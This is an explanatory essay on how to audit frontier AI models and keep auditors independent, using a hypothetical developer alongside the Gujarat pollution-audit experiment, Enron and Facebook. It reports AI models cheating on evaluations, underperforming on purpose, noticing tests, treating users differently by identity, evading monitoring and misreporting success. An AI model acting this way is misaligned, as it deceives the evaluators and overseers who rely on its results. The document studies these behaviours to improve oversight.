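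The records may be even more useful than the auditor's conclusion. A dated review with a name on it shows what the company knew before a release and who accepted the risk. If the model later causes harm, a court or an attorney general can start from that record, and the company can't easily claim that nobody had considered the danger. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. A compliance auditor can check that the document exists, and someone with the skills to test the model can then check whether those conditions have already occurred.

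## Testing what the model and its safeguards do

Auditors need outcome testing to check Northmoor's second promise, that its safeguards refuse at least 99% of requests in a defined harmful class. Counting refusals is easier than deciding which requests to send, what counts as a refusal, and how far the result applies to requests that nobody sent.

### From a harmful class to a percentage

The auditor first has to define the class of requests precisely enough that two people sorting the same requests would agree on nearly all of them. "Help with biological weapons" is too loose, since a medical student and a poisoner might both ask how a toxin affects cells. The definition needs examples of requests that belong in the class and requests that don't. It should also specify what counts as one request. If someone asks for the same thing in twenty messages and gets it in the last one, Northmoor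 has refused 95% of the messages but still given the person the answer.

Next, the auditor draws the requests, which can come from real users, experts, or another AI model, the cheapest source. When the UK's AISI studied how people ask a model about its identity, it found that people's questions were far more diverse than machine-written ones, and that only 31% of people asked directly when the situation was ambiguous. Phrasing and context also affected what the model disclosed more than the choice of model did. A set of 300 machine-written requests could therefore test little more than one style of asking. Close rewordings cause a similar problem, because the sampling formula used for Northmoor's records assumes independent draws, and 300 versions of the same ten questions amount to far fewer than 300 independent requests.

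The auditor then confirms that the product customers use contains the right model, and runs the requests through that product with its real filters and standing instructions. The model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because its output is partly random. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how many times to send each request and how to count mixed results.

Another AI model usually grades the answers, because people can't read 100,000 of them. The grader can miss harmful answers, for example when a model declines a request and then adds a "general overview" that contains most of the dangerous steps. If the grader misses one harmful answer in five, finding no harmful answers in 300 requests would support an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate instead of 1%, and the auditor could no longer confirm Northmoor's promise.

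Human experts should therefore grade a random share of the answers without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. Human graders can make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming some coding runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The grader seemed to be wrong, based on the model's own account of its work, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its code.

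The last step is to state the uncertainty. By the sampling formula, about 300 requests without a failure support a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and a bound of one in a million needs about three million. Most real tests produce some failures, and the result is then less clear than it looks. With 1,000 requests, the auditor could conclude the following, again at 95% confidence:

| Requests answered, out of 1,000 | Conclusion about the 99% promise |
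|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Northmoor keeps it |
| 5 to 15 | The test can't settle it |
| 16 or more | Northmoor breaks it |

Ten answers would be exactly 1%, in the middle of the range where the test is inconclusive. With 10,000 requests, that range shrinks to between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Northmoor and the auditor should agree beforehand whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a fail. If the true refusal rate is exactly 99%, an auditor who requires proof that Northmoor keeps the promise will get it only about 3% of the time.

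### An attacker keeps trying

The percentage applies only to requests like the ones in the sample. A criminal's requests aren't random, because after a refusal the criminal changes the request and tries again, then keeps whatever works. Even plain repetition can be enough. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Once somebody finds a reliable weakness, other people can exploit it too, even though the refusal rate for ordinary requests may still be above 99%.

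An auditor concerned about criminal misuse therefore needs a second test, in which skilled people attack the safeguards. Instead of a rate, a useful report would state who attacked, how long they spent, what access and tools they had, and what they got out of the model. "Two specialists found nothing in 40 hours" is informative if the likely attacker is an amateur who has only a weekend to spend, but much less so if the attacker is a government. Northmoor doesn't specify which test its promise has to pass, though most readers would probably assume that it covers people who deliberately try to get past the safeguards.

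Hard requests are also a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether OpenAI's next model would produce more or less of various kinds of forbidden content. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other took a random sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 7 times, about as often as chance would, and the ordinary conversations did so 12 times. An auditor who runs only one kind of test to save money therefore can't report the results as covering both.

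### Finding something and finding nothing

Testers can prove that a safeguard can fail by getting one harmful answer, but even a thousand refusals don't prove that it always works. Similarly, a high score on a test of dangerous abilities shows that the model has them, but a low score may only reflect poor tools or too little time.

To study how models hide abilities, researchers train "password-locked" models, which hide an ability unless the request contains a password. Other researchers then try to bring the ability out without the password. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), retraining brought out the hidden abilities in a 2025 benchmark, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal state while it runs, did not. The 2026 paper reports a form of steering that works as well as retraining. An auditor who had tried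 only the older form could have reported that these models lacked abilities they had. The experiments show how much a negative finding depends on the tester's methods, but not how often ordinary models hide abilities, because researchers trained these models to do so.

A positive finding is stronger, but the auditor still has to check how the model got the answer. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model may find them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers, which is an impressive ability but not the one BrowseComp is meant to measure.

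Cheating caused even more trouble in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR graded these runs:

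| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Publishing only the first would have followed its normal method, but readers would have had little idea how fragile that figure was.

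### How hard the tester tries

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it clearer instructions, better tools or more attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's ability that omits details of the elicitation is really about a test set-up. It cites METR's 2024 finding that elicitation mattered much more than model version on some agent tasks.

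How capable a model appears in a test depends partly on its computing budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests of hacking skill at different limits on how many tokens a model could use per task. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimated length of task they complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. Around 8% of the tasks were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens. In a harder exercise, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

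The gains from extra computing depend on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with computing limits between ten and a thousand times the usual ones. Scores kept rising in hacking and hard mathematics, but on medical questions every model levelled off within its usual budget. According to AISI, extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. A model can run an exploit to see whether it works, but it can't try out medical advice on a patient. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined tester could probably get higher scores.

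Newer models also benefit more from large token budgets. AISI's estimate of recent progress in hacking was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator who kept using a budget set in 2025 would underestimate both what the latest models can do and how fast models are improving.

An auditor can't test with an unlimited budget, and may reasonably ignore attacks that no criminal could afford. But prices fall quickly, so the auditor would often need to revisit that judgement. AISI recommends reporting how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the auditor should report it as a minimum. In AISI's separate study of simulated network attacks, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

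### Worn-out tests

A test becomes less useful when models pass nearly all of it. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's hacking suite, even at the lowest budget. AISI could tell that both models were very capable but could not put a firm upper limit on their ability. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate for the best models is partly an extrapolation.

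An auditor's conclusion from a high score depends on the developer's claim. If the developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous skill, a near-perfect score on a hard test refutes the claim, even if the test has no harder questions left. But to check a claim that the model is only slightly better than the last one, the auditor needs a test on which both models still fail some tasks. New tasks of this kind are expensive to write, check and keep off the internet.

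### Models that notice the test

Safety tests often look different from normal use. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or a real user. The copies labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. These figures measure whether the model can recognise a test when asked, but auditors worry more about the model suspecting one unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its own reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

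Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

It would be convenient for auditors if test awareness always made a model behave better, because they could then treat every result as a best case. The evidence is more mixed:

- When peralice added a line stating that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Its predecessor barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.
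- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose, or a false one, changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.
- In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), telling models about the evaluation moved three kinds of behaviour in the direction that looks safer. For one of them, deliberate underperformance, that meant slightly more underperformance. In a test of dangerous abilities, this would make a model look less capable than it is.

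An auditor can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount, because the direction of its effect seems to depend on the model, the task and what the model takes the test to be for. Comparing a model's behavior on the same task with and without signs of a test gives a rough measure of the effect for that model. An auditor who reports safety results should publish this comparison with them.

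Developers have not always provided this information. When Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it couldn't rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internals and found that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. That criticism is fair, because the 43% figure is a good reason to doubt the audit's results but doesn't show whether they are too favourable or too harsh.

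A model can notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so counting mentions is not a reliable way to measure how often it notices one. According to Forkast, Apollo found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, and warned that the fall was not clearly an improvement. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or just as many but mentioned fewer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal state into text. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had taken a situation for a test without mentioning it. An outside auditor could use such a tool only with access to the model's internals.

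### Models that respond to who is asking

A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the nonprofit lab Transluce, published the most detailed study of this so far. They presented Anthropic's Claude models with 280 user identities through Claude Code, a coding tool that shows the model the user's email address. The identities came in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary members of the public. For each task, they used the same set of about 100 items with every identity, so only the apparent user changed.

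The model had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests. The user's identity should not have affected the first three tasks. On average, the model's responses were slightly more cautious and critical for well-known people in AI than for ordinary users. Its confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimated chance of solving the problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale.

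The effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. For the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to be suspicious and gave substantive help 13 points less often. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the differences were almost certainly an accident of training.

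The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Askell's name lowered confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. A full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 produced similar average shifts but different names at the top, with Askell only 45th. The latest Claude and GPT models mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in under 3% of their reasoning, so an auditor who reads the reasoning would usually miss the effect.

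These results support only limited conclusions. The researchers ran the full study on tasks that had shown an effect in a smaller pilot. Several other tasks, mostly ones with more clear-cut answers, had shown none. Much of the study also measured a model's descriptions of itself, which may differ from its behavior. The study does not show a model hiding a dangerous ability from an auditor.

On average, well-known people in AI got outright refusals about as often as ordinary users, so a refusal rate measured by Northmoor's auditor might hold up well. The amount of useful help varied much more, so a promise about harmful content would be harder to confirm from the auditor's own account. Invented employees of AI organisations caused smaller shifts in the same direction as famous people, so an unknown auditor with a work email address could still be affected. The auditor can measure the difference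 by sending identical requests as an ordinary customer and as a member of the audit team. If the results differ, the conclusion should state which kind of user it covers.

### Sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking." One way to do this is to examine records of ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misreporting success. For example, one agent said it had converted a set of tests, though it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

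Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the identity study, wasn't convinced that sampling real use is enough. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Krywko. He is clearly right when the decision is whether to release a model, because the public hasn't used it yet. Sampling real use is better suited to checking whether the earlier tests were accurate.

The simulation by Williams and colleagues partly answers Steinhardt by putting a new model into old conversations before release. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. The method would also have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted this fault in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues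 attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers could reduce. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that fault rates would stay the same as in the previous model, though they did better for faults whose rates changed a lot.

Another difficulty for outside auditors is that the best conversations to sample belong to the developer. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predictions were within a factor of about three of the real rates. For six kinds of agent-related fault, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An auditor with public data could learn something about Northmoor's chatbot, but would need the company's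 own records to assess its agents.

OpenAI has those records. It ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for its Sol model. It acknowledged that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations show. An auditor could add a lot by checking how OpenAI selected the tasks and regrading some of the results.

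### After the test

Even an accurate result goes out of date when the configuration drifts, as at Northmoor, or when users start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues compared how much fault rates changed while one OpenAI model was in use with how much they changed when the next model replaced it. The typical fault's rate varied more while a single model was in use. The change of model mattered more only for the faults that varied most.

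OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from users. For an auditor, the size of the change matters more than its cause. A certificate that names a model version could be out of date even if the version number hasn't changed. Northmoor's auditor should repeat the refusal test after each change to the model, its filters or its instructions, and at regular intervals to catch changes in what users ask. Each repeat needs new requests, because Northmoor may have improved its safeguards only against the old ones.

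### Forecasts of rare catastrophes

For the worst harms, where even one dangerous answer could be too many, it is almost impossible to confirm that a model's failure rate is low enough. Suppose people send Northmoor's model 100,000 requests a year for help with a pathogen. A failure rate of one in a million would mean a dangerous answer about once a decade. Confirming that rate would take three million tests without a failure, as many requests as the public would send in 30 years. If an AI grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, experts would have to investigate about 300 false alarms, and one real failure among the flagged replies would leave the rate unconfirmed.

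Simulations of ordinary use have the same limit. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This could help a great deal if somebody already knows roughly where the danger is, but not if the danger first becomes possible when the model gets a new tool, because the old conversations contain no examples of it.

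A forecast of catastrophe also depends on things that tests of the model don't measure, such as whether someone wants to misuse an answer, has the equipment to act on it, and escapes notice. Each estimate may be reasonable, but assessors have no record of past AI catastrophes to check the combined figure against. They can still examine the argument for missing steps, optimistic assumptions, and evidence that would support the opposite conclusion equally well.

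METR had to work this way with GPT-5.6 Sol because it didn't trust any of its three time-horizon estimates. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, since this suggested that the company would notice something worse.

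That inference is plausible, but it becomes harder to draw as models improve. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean test result could then mean either that the model is safer or that its faults are better hidden. According to METR, telling the two apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations don't provide.

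## Who pays the auditor and how independence fails

A developer usually decides how much access its assessors get, and a commercial auditor depends on it for the fee as well. A company that controls either can influence a report without anyone writing a false sentence. Suppose Northmoor's auditor has found that one of the year's forty releases, the flagship, had no signed risk review. Six kinds of pressure could soften what readers learn about it:

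| Source of pressure | How it could shape a report that contains no false statement |
|---|---|
| Fees and repeat business | The auditor wants next year's contract, so it agrees to a scope that leaves the flagship out |
| Selling advice | The auditor's consultants designed the release procedure, so the report doesn't discuss whether the procedure was any good |
| Shared investors or funders | A bad report would hurt someone who funds both organisations, so the auditor publishes it after Northmoor's next share sale |
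| Dependence on access | Northmoor could refuse to let the auditor back in, so the auditor doesn't contest a redaction |
| Job moves | A member of the audit team hopes to work at Northmoor and describes the missing signature as "an isolated exception" |
| Friendship on site | The auditor has lunch with the officer every week and mentions the problem only in a private letter |

Independence can fail without anyone in the table being corrupt. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies from two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid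 agency plausibly had more business at stake.

That comparison suggests that fees matter, but companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in many ways. Duflo and colleagues provide much stronger evidence because they randomized the auditors' incentives.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to get an annual environmental audit. The plants in the study each hired and paid a private firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false readings, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

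The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some auditors would supply a report for less than half that. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

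Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, starting in 2009. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
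4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant. For 73% of plants, they reported readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading looks compliant without being suspiciously good. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and 19% in the band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

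The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and closed nearly 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges'. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of the plants in the band just under the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This result also suggests that impartiality is more achievable than the earlier work implied, at least for auditors who spend about three days a year at each plant.

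### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrank the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had reason to think the high readings were genuine.

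The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most, and many were still over the limit afterwards. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. In over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities. It did so in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Better audits apparently reduced pollution mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

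Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show which of the four parts had an effect, because each plant got either the whole package or none of it. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

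The evidence about the accuracy pay, which started a year later than the rest, is weaker. When the accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. The pay could have caused the jump, but something else could have changed at the start of the second year.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors got higher fees without back-checks, they could pocket the money and keep inventing readings. If they faced back-checks but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still win them work. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but the Gujarat experiment didn't test the parts separately, so it doesn't show that pooled fees work on their own.

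An AI version would also be harder to run. 3ie, which helped fund the research, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the Gujarat regulator approved the changes and joined the study team. Illinois has no comparable regulator for AI auditors. A pollution reading also has a right answer, so a second technician can check it two weeks later. A second auditor could recheck Northmoor's signatures in the same way and, with more effort, its refusal rate, but could not verify whether its thresholds are strict enough.

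Another problem is that there may be too few AI audits to sample. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If Illinois had five large developers, back-checking 20% of their audits would mean checking one a year, and the other four auditors would go unchecked. Repeating a random fifth of the tests in every audit would be better.

### Enron and the accounting reforms

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it other services. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the other work, so an argument with Enron's managers could have cost it more than the audit fee. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

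Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms and banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. The Act also required the partner in charge of each audit to hand over after five years. It gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also supported making companies change audit firms periodically, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

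In 2024 the PCAOB still found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest US firms the figure was 20%, down from 26%. The PCAOB picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. A finding also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong or that the auditor was trying to please the client. But these firms have experience, detailed standards and a regulator that can fine them, and AI auditors will start with none of these.

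Inspectors can be compromised too. From 2015, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used confidential information from PCAOB staff to learn which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine. This gave KPMG a chance to revise those files. In 2019 the SEC fined it $50 million for this and for staff cheating on training exams. A back-check is worth little if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open, so whoever runs back-checks on AI audits will need rules on staff moving to audit firms.

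### Facebook's clean privacy report

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about privacy. The FTC's final order in 2012 required the company to have an outside professional assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. PwC concluded that from February 2015 to February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

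In December 2015, during that period, a newspaper reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data without their knowledge. The scandal became much bigger in 2018, and in 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the 2012 order.

PwC's conclusion may still have been true within its scope. An outside app had collected the data before the assessment period began, and PwC was evaluating controls that Facebook had designed. Nobody has shown that PwC softened its findings to keep the client. But readers who took the clean report to mean that Facebook was protecting their data properly learned from the press that it was not.

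The FTC's 2019 order tried to make Facebook's assessor more independent. It requires the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers say. It also lets the FTC approve and remove the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to satisfy the FTC as well as Facebook, although Facebook still pays for the work.

### METR's account of its own independence

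METR has tried to remove the pressure of fees by refusing payment for its assessments. It receives donations and a small income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

The donations still create some indirect links. METR's supporters include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of the money that fund directs comes from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Readers of a METR report on Anthropic might want to know about this link, although there is no sign that Tallinn has tried to influence METR's work. Many people who worry about AI risk have funded both developers and their critics.

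Free use of the companies' models is a larger benefit. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that METR and Redwood Research used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. METR took no payment for the work. Credits used to investigate the company that supplied them are hardly a bribe, since they can't be spent like cash. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which is closer to a subsidy.

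The credits also made the investigators depend on OpenAI for their tools, as they already did for the evidence. The researchers warned that relying on AI for the analysis could weaken the investigation. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. An auditor who has to use AI to read the evidence should repeat at least some of the analysis with another company's model, if the terms of access allow it.

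OpenAI's agreement with the investigators also limited what they could examine. METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, according to its opening, which beSpacific reposted. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR stated these limits prominently, but a reader who remembers only that independent investigators looked into the incident may assume that they covered all of it.

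In its *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies, METR wrote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions during it. It cited the companies' right to withdraw silently as an example. METR also had "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. This is normally good editing, but METR describes doing it only for unflattering claims. If METR held claims in a company's favour to a lower standard, the report would be too positive overall, even though each omission was reasonable. METR could address this by applying the same standard to flattering claims and stating that it had done so.

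METR stands by its conclusions, and its record includes some blunt criticism. In its May review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on, but it can't show how many smaller criticisms METR softened or dropped. METR raises this question itself, which few auditors of any kind are candid enough to do.

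### Assessors who need less from the company

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a payment policy that is almost the opposite of METR's. Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it doesn't accept grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

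Apollo's approach exposes it to pressure to win repeat business, which METR mostly avoids. But if more states require annual audits, donors are unlikely to pay for all of them, and arguably shouldn't, since developers can afford them. Some version of Apollo's rules is therefore likely to become the norm, and protecting auditors' independence would require limits on a developer's power to choose and dismiss its auditor.

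Dependence on access is harder to remove. Buck writes that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. An organisation in that position can be ruder to developers, but it may know less, because it has to work from public information whenever a company shuts it out.

An assessor could also penalise companies for refusing access, so that they gain less by refusing. But Buck points out that this can make a grade less credible to people inside the company. AI Lab Watch, a website that graded developers on safety, gave Google a poor mark for security because it had disclosed so little. Some people at Google DeepMind found the grade less credible because they saw, or thought they saw, that the company's security was better. An assessor could avoid this problem by writing "we could not check this" and giving no grade, but that would put less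 pressure on the company to disclose more.

### Auditors with a desk and a badge

Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to talk to people as well as read documents, but he told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays "really become part of the company". He said the staff become almost their friends, which makes criticism difficult. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that the auditors would gradually come to see things as the company does.

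Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, which partly supports Edwards. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a confidential review of its bank supervision from David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School. Beim found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks, and one employee said that capture had set in within three weeks. Evaluators who are present only because the company invited them are in a weaker position than those supervisors, who worked for a public body with legal powers.

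The Gujarat results offer little reassurance about embedded auditors, because the auditors in that study were rarely on site. The METR staff embedded at Anthropic could spend months among people who share many of their interests and, in some cases, their social circles. Sympathy could also affect which questions they ask, and back-checks would not reveal the questions they left out.

Auditors should still work on site, because they can learn some things only by talking to staff, but different people should write the conclusions. A colleague who has never met Northmoor's officer could read the file on the missing signature and ask why it ended up in a private letter. This adds little work, though the second reader would need access to the same confidential material. Changing the on-site team every year or two would also help, as long as one experienced member stays on to explain how the company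 works.

### Comparing the remedies

The laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 adopt some of the standard remedies, mostly the cheaper ones:

| Remedy | Pressure it mainly relieves | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees tied to the result | Fees | Yes | Yes, for verifiers the state designates |
| Pooled fees | Fees and repeat business | No | No |
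| Assignment by a regulator | Repeat business | No | No |
| Rotation of audit firms | Repeat business and friendship | No | No |
| Ban on selling advice | Selling advice | Unclear, since the Act bans an undefined "financial interest" | Partly; auditors can't assess what they designed or ran |
| Limits on job moves | Job moves | No | Partly; they cover the period before and during the audit |
| Back-checks | Any pressure that distorts a finding someone can recheck | No | No, though the state can investigate complaints |
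| Right to publish | Dependence on access | Partly; the company must publish a redacted report | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Pressure to keep quiet | Yes, at the developer | Yes, at the audit firm |

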